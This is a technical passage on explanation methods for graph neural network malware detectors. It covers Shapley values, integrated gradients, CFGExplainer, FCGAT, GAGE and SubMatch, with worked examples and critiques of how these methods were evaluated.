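PGExplainer's scores for a new file are predictions of which edges matter to the detector, made without running an altered version of that file through it. If the file belongs to a new family or comes from an unfamiliar compiler, the ranking may reflect patterns from other programs that do not hold for this one. Because the scores come from node embeddings, they may also partly reflect nearby blocks. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025), a survey, describes PGExplainer as aiming at a model-level explanation, meaning an account of the detector's general behaviour. The shared network draws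 on many programs, but its output is a ranking of one program's edges, not a general rule.

Like GNNExplainer's mask, the top-ranked edges can form scattered pieces. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) reports that this lowers both methods' measured stability, because scattered selections from slightly altered graphs overlap less. It cautions that such results apply under a strict limit on the number of edges and do not rank the methods' overall quality.

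### Shapley values for the three-region program

SubgraphX scores parts of a graph by their Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The detector's score is the winnings, and parts of the program are the players. The simplest version for the example program has three players: region A (the decoding loop), region B (the password theft) and region C (the compiler's startup code). Suppose that a detector gives these malicious scores when only the listed regions keep their features and every other block's features are zero:

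| Regions kept | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.85 |
| B and C | 0.75 |
| A, B and C | 0.95 |

How much a region adds depends on which other regions are already present. Region A adds 0.20 to an empty program, 0.30 if B is present and 0.15 if C is present. To account for this, we compute Shapley values by adding the regions one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each region contributes.

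| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| B, A, C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| B, C, A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| C, A, B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C, B, A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.208 | 0.108 | 0.533 |

The averages add up to 0.85, the difference between the full program's score and the empty program's. The startup code, C, ranks first because it raises the detector's score more than A or B in every order. The code that steals the passwords ranks last. This ranking describes the detector correctly, but an analyst who reads it as a list of suspicious code would start with the only harmless region. C's value of 0.533 is its average contribution to this detector's score, not the probability that C is malicious.

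The same calculation can be written as a formula. For a player $i$ among a set of players $P$, with $f(S)$ the score when only the players in $S$ are present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

For region A, the fractions are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone, and 1/3 for B and C together. This gives 0.20/3 + 0.30/6 + 0.15/6 + 0.20/3 = 0.208, as before.

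### How SubgraphX searches

Nobody tells SubgraphX where the regions are, so it has to search for a good group of blocks. It treats each candidate group as one player and every other block as a separate player. To score region C exactly, it would have six other players, 64 combinations of them and two detector runs for each combination. Yuan and colleagues reduce this in two ways. They count only the blocks within $L$ steps of the candidate as players, where $L$ is the detector's number of message-passing rounds, and they average over $T$ randomly sampled combinations:

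$$\phi(G_i) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(f(S_t \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S_t)\bigr)$$

They used 100 samples. A plain average of them estimates the Shapley value only if each set of players is drawn with a probability equal to its fraction in the exact formula. Shuffling the players and taking those that come before the candidate would do this.

Monte Carlo tree search chooses which groups to score. It starts with the whole graph and removes one block at a time until the group is small enough to be an explanation, and then it starts again from the top. At each step it picks the removal $a$ with the highest value of

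$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C(k)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

$R(a)$ is the estimated Shapley value of the group left after the removal, $Q(a)$ is the average final score of earlier descents that made that removal, and $C(a)$ counts those descents. $\lambda$ weights the second term, which shrinks as more descents make the same removal, so early descents try different removals and later ones favor those that led to high scores. Yuan and colleagues made 20 descents and considered at most 12 removals per step, chosen by how many connections each block has.

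SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule in the reported timings. Scoring the groups exactly took more than 10 hours. Running time grows quickly with graph size. At those settings, one step can take 2,400 detector runs, so a single descent from a 1,000-block program to 50 blocks could take up to 950 steps, or about 2.3 million runs. At a millisecond per run that is 38 minutes, although the search can reuse scores for groups it has already visited. In a separate test, the average time fell from 107 to 22 seconds when the search considered the most-connected blocks for removal first, but the explanations were somewhat less faithful.

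The explainer samples combinations at random, so two runs can return different groups, especially if several groups have similar scores. Scores for different candidates also don't add up to the detector's score, because each candidate defines a new set of players and two candidates may overlap.

SubgraphX also requires an explanation to be connected, so whenever a removal splits the graph, it keeps only the largest piece. Removing C2 from the example leaves region A, region B and the pair C1 and C3. A and B tie for largest with three blocks each, so SubgraphX discards one of them along with the pair. If the disassembler missed the call to B, the graph is already in two pieces, and the first removal would normally discard all three of B's blocks. The static CFGs of Mohammadian and colleagues averaged fewer than two blocks per component, so the rule would discard nearly every component at the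 start of the search. A low rank, or no rank at all, is therefore weak evidence that the detector did not use a piece of code.

*Recent Advances in Malware Detection* reports another objection, from the developers of the explainer GStarX. They argue that Shapley values are unsuitable for GNNs because the values do not account for graph structure. The fractions in the formula depend only on the number of players in a combination, so regions A and B together get the same fraction as A and C together, even though A and B are connected only through C. GStarX uses a different value from game theory that takes the connections into account.

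### Saliency and guided backpropagation

Saliency is the simplest gradient method. It computes the gradient of the detector's score with respect to each input and uses the gradient's magnitude as that input's importance. This requires one forward and one backward pass, which took 0.01 to 0.03 seconds in the tests by Nerini and colleagues. The result is the same every time if the analyst has switched off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

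A gradient describes only very small changes, and it can be zero for an input that decided the verdict. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-input network. In a malware version of the example, a detector's score rises from 0 to 1 as the number of network calls goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. For a program with two network calls, the gradient is zero because a slightly larger or smaller number would leave the score at 1. Saliency therefore gives the calls no importance, although the score would be 0 without them.

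Saliency values are also hard to compare between files. When the score is a two-class softmax probability $p$, every gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Saliency values therefore tend to be small throughout a file that the detector classifies confidently, but their order within the file is unaffected.

As the gradient travels back through the network, guided backpropagation passes on only the non-negative values at each ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is usually cleaner because influences that lower the score along the way drop out, but an analyst may want to see those influences. If a block makes the program look benign and nearly prevents the detection, guided backpropagation may show nothing for it. Its values are no longer the true gradient, so they do not measure how much the score would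 change. The method takes about as much computation as saliency and is equally repeatable. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can also give zero to an input that matters.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the flat-region problem by comparing the input with a baseline, an input meant to represent the absence of evidence. It moves from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$ in a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way:

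$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the detector's score, $x_i$ is one feature of one block, and $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real program. In the example with two network calls and a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by 2, the difference between the real program and the baseline, gives an importance of 1, which is the whole score.

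This agreement always holds, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i IG_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and completeness lets the analyst check whether there are enough of them. If a program scores 0.95 and the baseline scores 0.10, the importances should add up to 0.85. If they add up to only 0.70, the analyst should use more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. Each point requires one forward and one backward pass, and the method involves no randomness once the baseline is fixed.

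The method's inventors argued that it was the only one of its type satisfying certain reasonable axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that no other attribution method using a baseline satisfies. One set combines completeness with linearity, a condition on symmetric inputs, and a rule that inputs the network ignores get zero. The axioms govern how the method divides the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

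### Choosing a baseline for a basic block

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, which contains no objects. A basic block has no obvious equivalent. The choice of baseline matters because every importance is relative to it, and changing the baseline can even change the sign. Suppose a detector's score rises by 0.01 for each instruction in a block, and block A2 has four instructions. A2 contributes +0.04 compared with a block of zero instructions, but −0.02 compared with an average benign block of six instructions.

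The simplest choice is to set every feature to zero. Herath and colleagues describe each block with twelve counts, so all zeros means a block with no instructions. No real block is empty, but their detector did process empty blocks in training as padding, though never with edges attached. Shokouhinejad and colleagues describe each block with 64 numbers from an autoencoder, where all zeros doesn't mean an empty block and may correspond to some odd mixture of instructions. Sundararajan and colleagues defend zero vectors for text by arguing that training gives unimportant words small vectors. That argument doesn't carry over to the autoencoder, because training it to reconstruct instructions doesn't favor small vectors for unimportant blocks.

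One alternative is the autoencoder's output for an all-zero instruction encoding. This is closer to "no code", but it is still not a block the detector was trained on. Another is the average block from benign programs. The explanation then describes how this program differs from typical harmless code, which may suit an analyst better, but any malicious code that resembles the average receives little attribution.

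Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero, which may not be the case for a malware detector. About 81% of the files used by Shokouhinejad and colleagues were malicious, so a detector trained on them might give even a blank program a high malware score. If the blank program scores 0.80 and the real one 0.95, the importances account for only the 0.15 difference. An analyst can run the method with two or three baselines and put more trust in blocks that rank highly under all of them.

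Scoring edges avoids having to define an empty block. The software gives each edge a weight of 1 and uses 0 as the baseline, so the baseline input is a program with all its blocks but no edges. The edge scores then add up to the difference between the detector's output for the full program and its output for the baseline. Whatever the blocks' features contribute on their own is part of the baseline output and is not credited to any edge.

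When the method scores features instead, the analyst usually ranks blocks by adding up each block's feature scores, so large positive and negative values can cancel. The total also does not show which instruction was responsible because, as Higgins and colleagues point out, combining a block's instructions into one list of numbers cannot be reversed.

### When the methods disagree

Two methods can rank inputs differently without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs. Suppose a detector does this with the number of network calls, 1, and the number of encoded strings, 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the entire score to the calls, because they are the smaller number all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value assigns half to each input, because neither raises the score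 without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the preference for one answer over the other as somewhat subjective.

The methods also remove different information. An edge mask cuts connections but keeps every block's features, while SubgraphX blanks features but keeps the connections. If a detector relies on the contents of the startup code, SubgraphX could therefore give a clear result while GNNExplainer gives an almost uniform mask. Either change can also create out-of-distribution inputs, and the scores may then partly reflect how the detector handles unfamiliar graphs.

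In 2019 Ying and colleagues argued against using gradients on graphs, because an edge is either present or absent and its gradient can be very large over a tiny interval. More recent evidence favours gradients. Nerini and colleagues removed edges in ranked order and counted how often the score fell faster than with a random order. It did so in 48% to 60% of comparisons for GNNExplainer, depending on the task, and in 83% to 100% for Input×Gradient, which multiplies each gradient by the input's value. Ties counted as losses, which lowers all the figures. None of the tasks involved classifying whole graphs, but Shokouhinejad and colleagues also found gradient methods ahead of both mask methods on malware CFGs.

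Nerini and colleagues attribute the result to the gradient methods' access to the model's internal weights. This can't be the full explanation, since GNNExplainer also uses the detector's gradients to train its mask. The mismatch between training with partially weighted edges and then keeping or removing each edge entirely may be just as important. For routine use, Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient, because integrated gradients was only marginally better and took about 100 times as long. Input×Gradient is a reasonable first choice for CFGs too, but it gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero and, like saliency, can miss features where the model's output is flat.

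According to *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection* (2025), the scores do not explicitly connect a verdict to meaningful behaviour in the software, whichever method produces them. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* recommends treating explanations in scientific applications as hypotheses for an expert to test. For the example program, the hypothesis is that the detector responds to the compiler's startup code. The analyst could test this by building a harmless program with the same compiler and checking whether the detector flags it too.

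## Explainers built for malware graphs

Since 2022, researchers have also built explainers for malware graphs. Some score blocks or whole functions, because analysts read those rather than edges. Others take the scores from inside the detector, or compare a program with stored pieces of other programs. Their developers mostly tested them by running the detector on the highlighted code alone and checking its verdict. None compared the highlighted code with code independently labelled as malicious.

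### How CFGExplainer learns its scores

Training a network to rank blocks normally requires examples labeled as important or unimportant. Herath and colleagues had none, because someone would have had to read every block of every program to label them. CFGExplainer instead trains two small networks together to reproduce the detector's verdicts, which requires no block labels.

It starts by running the part of the detector that computes node embeddings. In their tests this gave 128 numbers, $z_j$, for each block $j$. A scoring network $\Theta_s$ converts each embedding into a score between 0 and 1, and CFGExplainer multiplies the embedding by that score:

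$$\psi_j = \Theta_s(z_j), \qquad \tilde{z}_j = \psi_j\, z_j$$

A block that scores 0.9 keeps most of its embedding, and one that scores 0.1 almost disappears. The other network, called the surrogate classifier, takes the weighted embeddings of all the blocks and outputs a probability for each class. For a batch of $m$ programs, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log Y_i[C_i]$$

$C_i$ is the class that the detector assigned to program $i$, and $Y_i[C_i]$ is the surrogate's probability for that class. If the detector assigns a program to the Zbot family and the surrogate gives Zbot a probability of 0.5, the program adds 0.69 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Training adjusts both networks to lower the loss, so the scoring network should learn to give high scores to embeddings that help the surrogate. Because $C_i$ is the class the detector assigned and not the true label, the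 surrogate also learns to copy the detector's mistakes. This is appropriate because the goal is to explain the detector's behavior.

GNNExplainer's loss penalizes every edge it keeps, but CFGExplainer's loss has no penalty for size, so CFGExplainer could give every block a high score. Halving all the scores and doubling the weights in the surrogate's first layer would also leave the predictions unchanged. A score of 0.9 therefore means nothing by itself, and an analyst can use the scores only to rank blocks.

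That order depends on the surrogate, a new classifier that Herath and colleagues trained because training the detector's own classifier would have changed the detector. They could instead have frozen the detector and trained only the scoring network, which is roughly what PGExplainer does with edges. If the decoding loop in region A of the example program and the startup code in region C both indicate the same malware family, the detector might rely on C while the surrogate produces the same classifications from A. The scores would then favour A even though the detector relied on C.

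### The pruning loop

After training, CFGExplainer discards the surrogate and uses the scoring network to take a program apart:

1. Run the detector on the current graph to get new embeddings.
2. Score all the remaining blocks.
3. Remove the lowest-scoring ones. With a step size of 10%, this is a tenth of the program's original number of blocks.
4. Repeat until no blocks are left. The order of removal, reversed, is the ranking.

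New embeddings are needed because removing a block changes what its neighbours receive through message passing. Suppose CFGExplainer removes three blocks per round from the example program. It might first remove A3, B3 and C3, which only return or exit, and then C1, C2 and B1. This leaves A1 and A2, which are still connected, and B2, which sends the passwords and is now isolated. SubgraphX would drop B2 here because it keeps only the largest connected piece, but CFGExplainer allows an explanation with several pieces. However, its search is greedy, so it cannot restore B1 if that block turns out to matter once C2 has gone.

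The published algorithm removes a block by deleting its edges but keeps its features. Under the standard GCN rule, each block counts as its own neighbour, so a removed block would still get an embedding, and Herath and colleagues' classifier uses the embeddings of all the blocks. If their software follows that rule, the "top 20%" graph still contains every block in the program, with edges only among the top 20%. To test whether the top blocks are enough on their own, an analyst should also blank the features of the others.

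### How CFGExplainer compared with general-purpose explainers

Herath and colleagues used 1,056 graphs, divided equally among eleven malware families and a benign class. The labels came from a majority vote of five antivirus scanners. Their detector, a three-layer GCN, classified 98% of the full graphs correctly. They then gave it only the part of each graph that an explainer had ranked highest.

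| Explainer | Accuracy on top 10% of blocks | Accuracy on top 20% of blocks | Training time | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 52.4% | 70.6% | 2 h 11 min | 3.9 min |
| PGExplainer | 19.0% | 33.9% | 2 h 46 min | 6.4 min |
| SubgraphX | 15.9% | 19.5% | None | 127.8 min |
| GNNExplainer | 10.5% | 16.7% | None | 42.8 min |

GNNExplainer's top tenth was barely better than guessing among twelve equal classes, which would be right 8.3% of the time. CFGExplainer came first by a wide margin, and by the fourth program its total time, including training, is no longer than GNNExplainer's. Its results at the 20% level ranged by family from 96% for Swizzor to 45% for Sdbot.

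Herath and colleagues give two reasons for CFGExplainer's lead. It learns from many programs at once, whereas GNNExplainer and SubgraphX start over on each one, and it scores blocks directly, whereas PGExplainer learns mainly about edges. The second difference may also have made the test easier for CFGExplainer, because a ranking of edges has to be converted into a ranking of blocks before the top 20% can be selected. The measure also has problems, since a detector may misclassify a fragment simply because it never saw fragments in training. For the Lmir family, the detector classified none of GNNExplainer's top-20% subgraphs correctly, which is worse than guessing. That suggests the fragments were pushing it towards some other class rather than just lacking information.

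The detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 70.6% when it was given only the fifth of each graph that CFGExplainer ranked highest, so for many programs something outside that fifth was necessary for the verdict. The top fifth can also be long, at 1,470 blocks for the largest program in the set. Herath and colleagues looked for suspicious patterns in the highlighted blocks of 11 to 15 samples from each family, but they had no independent labels to compare with their readings.

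### FCGAT: attention over functions

Someya, Otsubo and Otsuka argued in *FCGAT* (2023) that a fifth of a CFG is too much for anyone to read, and ranked functions instead. Their detector, also called FCGAT, gives each function an attention weight, which determines how much that function contributes to the summary of the program. The analyst reads these weights directly, without a separate explainer.

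FCGAT converts each instruction into a vector of 100 numbers with Word2vec, a language-processing method that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. It averages the vectors in each function, then does one round of message passing on the function call graph. Someya and colleagues reversed the call direction for message passing, so information flows from a called function to its caller. In the example program, region B's vector would pick up information from `send`. They used only one round because more would dilute each function's own features.

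A component called Set2Set then combines the function vectors $u_i$ into one vector for the program. It works in four steps. At each step $t$ it produces a query vector $q_t$, compares it with every function, and takes a weighted average:

$$a_{i,t} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot q_t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j \cdot q_t)}, \qquad r_t = \sum_i a_{i,t}\, u_i$$

The weights $a_{i,t}$ are positive and add up to 1 over the whole program. In the fourth step, FCGAT ranks functions by these weights. The message-passing layer also has attention weights, but Someya and colleagues decided against showing them to analysts. Those weights add up to 1 over each function's neighbours, so a function that is another function's only neighbour gets the maximum weight of 1, however unimportant it is.

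FCGAT classified malware well, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of about 98% on two collections of malware families. To test the ranking, Someya and colleagues kept only the functions with the highest weights and ran the classifier again, using 23,369 samples in eight broad categories, such as trojan, worm and ransomware.

| Functions kept | Average number of functions | Accuracy |
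|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2 | 69.7% |
| 10% | 56.9 | 71.7% |
| 40% | 226.5 | 69.0% |
| 50% | 283.0 | 78.2% |
| 100% | 565.4 | 95.1% |

Someya and colleagues conclude that about six functions can characterise a piece of malware, and they compare their 71.7% at the 10% level with CFGExplainer's 52.4%. But 15,674 of their samples were trojans, so always answering "trojan" would give 67.1% accuracy. The six functions improve on that by less than three percentage points, and accuracy hardly changes until half the functions are present. This would be expected if the classifier called nearly every small fragment a trojan, but confirming that would require accuracy figures for each category. CFGExplainer's test had twelve equal classes, so its 52.4% is a much larger gain over a constant answer. Someya and colleagues also ran their test on the samples they had used to train the model.

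The highlighted functions were judged mainly by name. In one sample of the GandCrab ransomware, functions named `aes_encrypt` and `aes_decrypt` had weights of 0.598 and 0.402, almost all of the weight. This is encouraging, because encryption is central to ransomware. In a second GandCrab sample, the same two functions ranked highest with weights of only 0.033 and 0.008, so more than 95% of the weight was spread over other functions. An analyst who saw only the ranking would miss that difference.

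Other results were less encouraging. The top function in 1,316 trojans belonged to packed files, which Someya and colleagues had tried to exclude. They note that FCGAT tends to recognise the packer. In another 709 trojans the top function was `CloseHandle`, which nearly every Windows program uses to release files and other resources.

### GAGE: genetic search

Saqib, Fung and colleagues (2024), in *GAGE*, criticized earlier methods for a different reason, which is that they alter code in ways that make no sense. In an example from Saqib's slides on *GAGE*, an encoder turns the instruction `mov rbx, rax` into the numbers 2.8 and 6.1. An explainer that shifts them to 1.4 and 3.9 then tests the detector on an instruction that does not exist. GAGE leaves the blocks' features unchanged and only chooses which edges to keep.

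It searches with a genetic algorithm. Each candidate explanation is a list of edge numbers, called a chromosome. GAGE starts with a population of candidates, combines pairs of them to make new ones, and changes some entries at random. It keeps the fittest for the next generation and repeats this for a set number of generations. Fitness is the distance between the detector's class probabilities for the whole program, $P_c$, and for the candidate, $Q_c$:

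$$\text{Fitness} = \sqrt{\sum_{c} (P_c - Q_c)^2}$$

GAGE ranks candidates with a lower distance higher. Suppose the whole program scores 0.93 for malicious and 0.07 for benign. A candidate that scores 0.90 and 0.10 has a distance of 0.042, and one that scores 0.99 and 0.01 has a distance of 0.085, so GAGE ranks the first higher. GNNExplainer's loss would reverse that order. GAGE's ranking is better if the aim is to explain the original score.

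Like SubgraphX, GAGE needs only the detector's outputs, and because it keeps or deletes each edge entirely, it avoids GNNExplainer's mismatch between the search and the final subgraph. But its developers' own objection still partly applies to it, because a program with most of its jumps deleted is not a real program either. The search space is also very large, since Saqib and colleagues' graphs had 3,567 edges on average. Many different sets of edges may give almost the same probabilities, and the fitness function would score them about equally, so separate runs could highlight different code.

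In the main comparison, GAGE reached an accuracy of 87% and CFGExplainer 83%. This gap is hard to interpret as a difference in the explanations, because the two methods used different kinds of graph. GAGE used a new representation whose block features preserve the order of instructions, while CFGExplainer used ordinary CFGs with instruction counts. Saqib and colleagues themselves attribute GAGE's weaker result on the Emotet family to the difference between the graphs.

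GAGE also has a higher reported "robustness score" than CFGExplainer (0.93 against 0.62). The score measures how much the explanatory subgraphs of two malware families differ in statistics such as the number of edges and the average block features. Robustness normally means that an explanation stays the same after a small change to the program, which this score doesn't test. Randomly chosen subgraphs would probably also score high if the families' full graphs differ, so a random baseline would have been useful.

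Saqib and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for malware. They tested GAGE on MUTAG, a chemistry dataset for recognising compounds that cause mutations, and found that it highlighted chlorine and hydrogen atoms in a mutagenic compound. This is some evidence that the search can find relevant parts of a molecule, but it doesn't carry over to a program with hundreds of blocks. They also read some of the highlighted code, which in benign programs included exception handling and security cookies, which are checks that a compiler inserts to catch memory corruption. A compiler can insert the same checks into malware, so their detector may have been recognising the compiler.

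### SubMatch: comparison with stored subgraphs

*Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection* (2025) introduces SubMatch, a method meant to connect a verdict to known behaviour. It stores pieces of earlier programs, called prototypes, and searches for them in new programs.

To build the store, SubMatch runs an ordinary explainer, such as integrated gradients, on each training program that the detector classified correctly. It then builds a connected subgraph by starting from the highest-scoring edge and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that touches the selection, up to a preset number. SubMatch runs the detector on this subgraph alone. If the verdict is the same as for the whole program, SubMatch stores the subgraph as a "verified" malicious or benign prototype.

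When the detector later flags a new program, SubMatch searches it for copies of the prototypes. The strict version requires the same connections and identical block features. The looser version accepts blocks whose feature vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Each block gets one point for every malicious prototype it matches. A block that matches only benign prototypes loses one point for each, and a block that matches nothing scores 0.

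"Verified" means only that the detector classified the highlighted region as malicious on its own, and nobody read the code. Suppose the detector relies on the startup code in region C. The explainer highlights C, the detector classifies C alone as malicious, and C enters the store as a verified malicious prototype. SubMatch would then mark the startup code in every flagged program from the same compiler, and the additional matches would look like more evidence that the code is malicious.

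The scoring rule makes this worse because any malicious match overrides all benign ones, so a block that matches one malicious prototype and fifty benign ones scores +1. The developers chose this rule to put security first, but code that also appears in fifty harmless programs is most likely shared library or compiler code, and the analyst can't tell that from the score.

The experiment used only 115 malicious and 320 benign files, with a fifth of them held out for testing. Of the 36 combinations of detector, explainer and matching method, the best matched 16 of the 23 malicious test programs. Under strict matching, none of the 23 matched a benign prototype. Under looser matching, some blocks in the example program matched both malicious and benign prototypes. The reported results cover only malicious test programs, so they don't show how often malicious prototypes also match harmless software.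 An analyst would need to know that before treating a match as suspicious.

### Explaining detectors made of several networks

Some newer detectors combine several networks, which raises the question of whose scores to show. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection*, trained three different GNNs and a further network, the meta-learner, that makes the final decision from their outputs. The meta-learner gives each GNN an attention weight $\alpha_i$ for the program in question. The explanation uses the same weights. An explainer scores the edges separately for each GNN, and the score of edge $k$ is

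$$\beta_k = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \tilde{\beta}_{i,k}$$

where $\tilde{\beta}_{i,k}$ is the score from GNN $i$, rescaled so that each GNN's scores add up to 1. If the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the edge from C2 to B1 scores 0.10, 0.02 and 0.04, its combined score is 0.064.

*Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a mixture of experts, a model in which a router chooses which components to use for each input. The model's six experts share message-passing layers but summarise the blocks differently, for example by their average or largest values. The router picks two experts per program and gives them weights, called gates, that add up to 1. The explainer runs only on those two and combines their edge scores using the gates, as in the formula above.

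The weighted sum is better justified here than in the stacked detector. In the mixture, the final class scores are a weighted sum of the experts' class scores. If the gates were fixed, integrated gradients on the whole model would give the same weighted sum of the experts' explanations, as long as nobody rescaled them first. In the stacked detector, the weighted outputs pass through several more layers, which can amplify one GNN's output and suppress another's, whatever their attention weights.

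However, the gates are not fixed, because the router computes them from the program. If a block in region C caused the router to select the first expert over the fifth, that block helped determine the verdict, but the explanation leaves out that influence.

The stacked detector was 86.1% accurate, compared with 83.7% for the best of its three GNNs. The mixture was 93.6% accurate, compared with 89.1% for the best earlier design. The published percentages correspond to test sets of only 166 and 156 files, so the improvements amount to four and seven files.

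Both studies evaluated explanations by fidelity alone. When the researchers kept only the highlighted edges, the stacked detector changed its verdict less often than the single GNNs did. When they removed those edges, the results were about the same. The second study compared five versions of the mixture, and the version that used two experts and balanced the load among them scored best. Both studies compared different models as well as different explanations, so a higher score may mean only that a model is less sensitive to missing edges. Neither study compared highlighted edges with known malicious code, and the 2025 one leaves tests with expert analysts to future work. An overview by Shokouhinejad and colleagues lists SubMatch and the stacked detector among six related studies from their research programme. The mixture comes from the same group and uses the same three file collections,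 so these results do not independently confirm one another.

### Whether attention or prototypes are better evidence

CFGExplainer, GAGE and the general-purpose explainers are post-hoc, meaning that they produce scores for a detector that has already been trained. Attention weights have the advantage of being part of the calculation that produced the verdict, so they don't rely on a second model whose account of it could be inaccurate. They also need no extra computation, are the same on every run, and don't require the detector to classify altered graphs.

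But an attention weight measures how much of a function's vector goes into the average, not how that vector affects the detector's output. Suppose two functions have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the detector's last layer turns their vectors into 0.5 and 3.0 points towards "malicious". Their contributions are then 0.3 and 1.2, so the function with the lower weight contributes four times as much. The weights are also never negative, so a function that makes the program look harmless can rank first. In FCGAT, the final layer receives the last query vector as well as the last average. That query depends on the three earlier steps, whose weights do not appear in the ranking.

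Herath and colleagues similarly call attention weights ambiguous. They argue that CFGExplainer's scores are better because they directly capture how important each embedding is to the classification. But the same objection applies to those scores, which also multiply a vector before it reaches a classifier that can give it little weight. That classifier is also only a stand-in for the detector. FCGAT's weights are better evidence on this point because they at least belong to the model that produced the verdict the analyst received.

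A post-hoc method that works on the detector itself avoids both problems. Integrated gradients, for example, takes the whole calculation into account and can give negative scores. It also works on detectors that weren't designed to be explained. It needs a baseline, but that seems a smaller weakness than ignoring everything after the attention step when the question is which code moved the score. An analyst with access to FCGAT could also combine the two approaches by setting one function's attention weight to zero in all four steps, sharing that weight among the other functions, and measuring how far the score falls. This would test the ranking without deleting anything from the graph.

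SubMatch makes its prototypes from post-hoc scores, so they are not really an alternative to those scores. If the explainer picked the wrong code in training, the stored prototypes contain the wrong code. Prototypes also fail on malware unlike anything in the store, which is where analysts most need help, and an attacker can prevent a strict match by changing a few instructions.

The main advantage of prototypes is that a match links two programs, and an analyst can check it by opening both. Matching also lets analysts reuse earlier work. If somebody reads a stored copy of region B and records that it sends browser passwords to a remote address, every later match comes with that finding, which stays true even if the detector is retrained. A search through a large collection of harmless software would show which prototypes are just common code. Neither step would have been a huge task for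 SubMatch, because its training set had about 92 malicious programs and each yielded at most one prototype for a given detector and explainer.

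## Reducing the scores to code an analyst can read

Explainers score every block or edge in a graph, but an analyst needs a short list of places to open in a disassembler. Keeping a fixed percentage doesn't guarantee a short list. At a minute per block, the 1,470 blocks in the top 20% of Herath and colleagues' largest graph would take about 24 hours to read. To shorten the list, the analyst has to choose which edges or blocks to keep, what unit of code to read, and where to stop. Each choice can change what the analyst reads, even if the scores stay the same.

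### Separate edges or one connected piece

The usual way to shorten a list of edge scores is to keep the highest ones, which Shokouhinejad and colleagues call Top-Edge Selection. This often produces scattered fragments. Their alternative, Greedy Edge-wise Composition (GEC), grows a single piece:

1. Select the edge with the highest score and the blocks at its two ends.
2. Among the edges that touch a selected block, add the one with the highest score, along with any new block it reaches.
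3. Repeat until the piece has $k$ edges, a number set beforehand.

SubMatch builds its prototypes the same way. Suppose an explainer gives the example program the scores below. The last two columns show the order in which each rule adds the edges. The three omitted edges score 0.15 or less and come last under both rules.

| Edge | Score | Top-Edge Selection | GEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A2 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
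| A2 to A1 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| B1 to B2 | 0.70 | 3 | 7 |
| C1 to C2 | 0.60 | 4 | 5 |
| A1 to A3 | 0.35 | 5 | 3 |
| C2 to A1 | 0.30 | 6 | 4 |
| B2 to B3 | 0.25 | 7 | 8 |
| C2 to B1 | 0.20 | 8 | 6 |

With four edges, Top-Edge Selection returns three fragments: A1 and A2, B1 and B2, and C1 and C2. GEC returns A1, A2, A3 and C2. The analyst can now see where the program calls the decoder, but not B2, which sends the passwords. GEC doesn't reach B2 until the seventh edge, because it can only get there through the low-scoring call from C2 to B1.

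GEC also doesn't look ahead. Replacing the edge from A1 to A3 with the one from C1 to C2 would give a connected piece with a total score of 2.60 instead of 2.35. GEC misses this piece because the edge from C1 to C2 doesn't touch the one it is building until C2 is in it. If the disassembler missed the call to B, GEC would never reach B2, however large $k$ was. In a very fragmented static CFG, GEC would usually run out of edges to add almost immediately.

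A compromise is to grow several small pieces. With two edges per piece, GEC would first select the loop between A1 and A2. It could then start again from the highest-scoring edge that touches neither block, which is B1 to B2, and add B2 to B3. The same four-edge budget covers the decoding loop and the whole password-theft function.

Shokouhinejad and colleagues proposed GEC because their detector was trained on connected graphs and might misclassify fragments. The detector did classify GEC's pieces more accurately, but this doesn't show that the pieces are easier for a person to understand.

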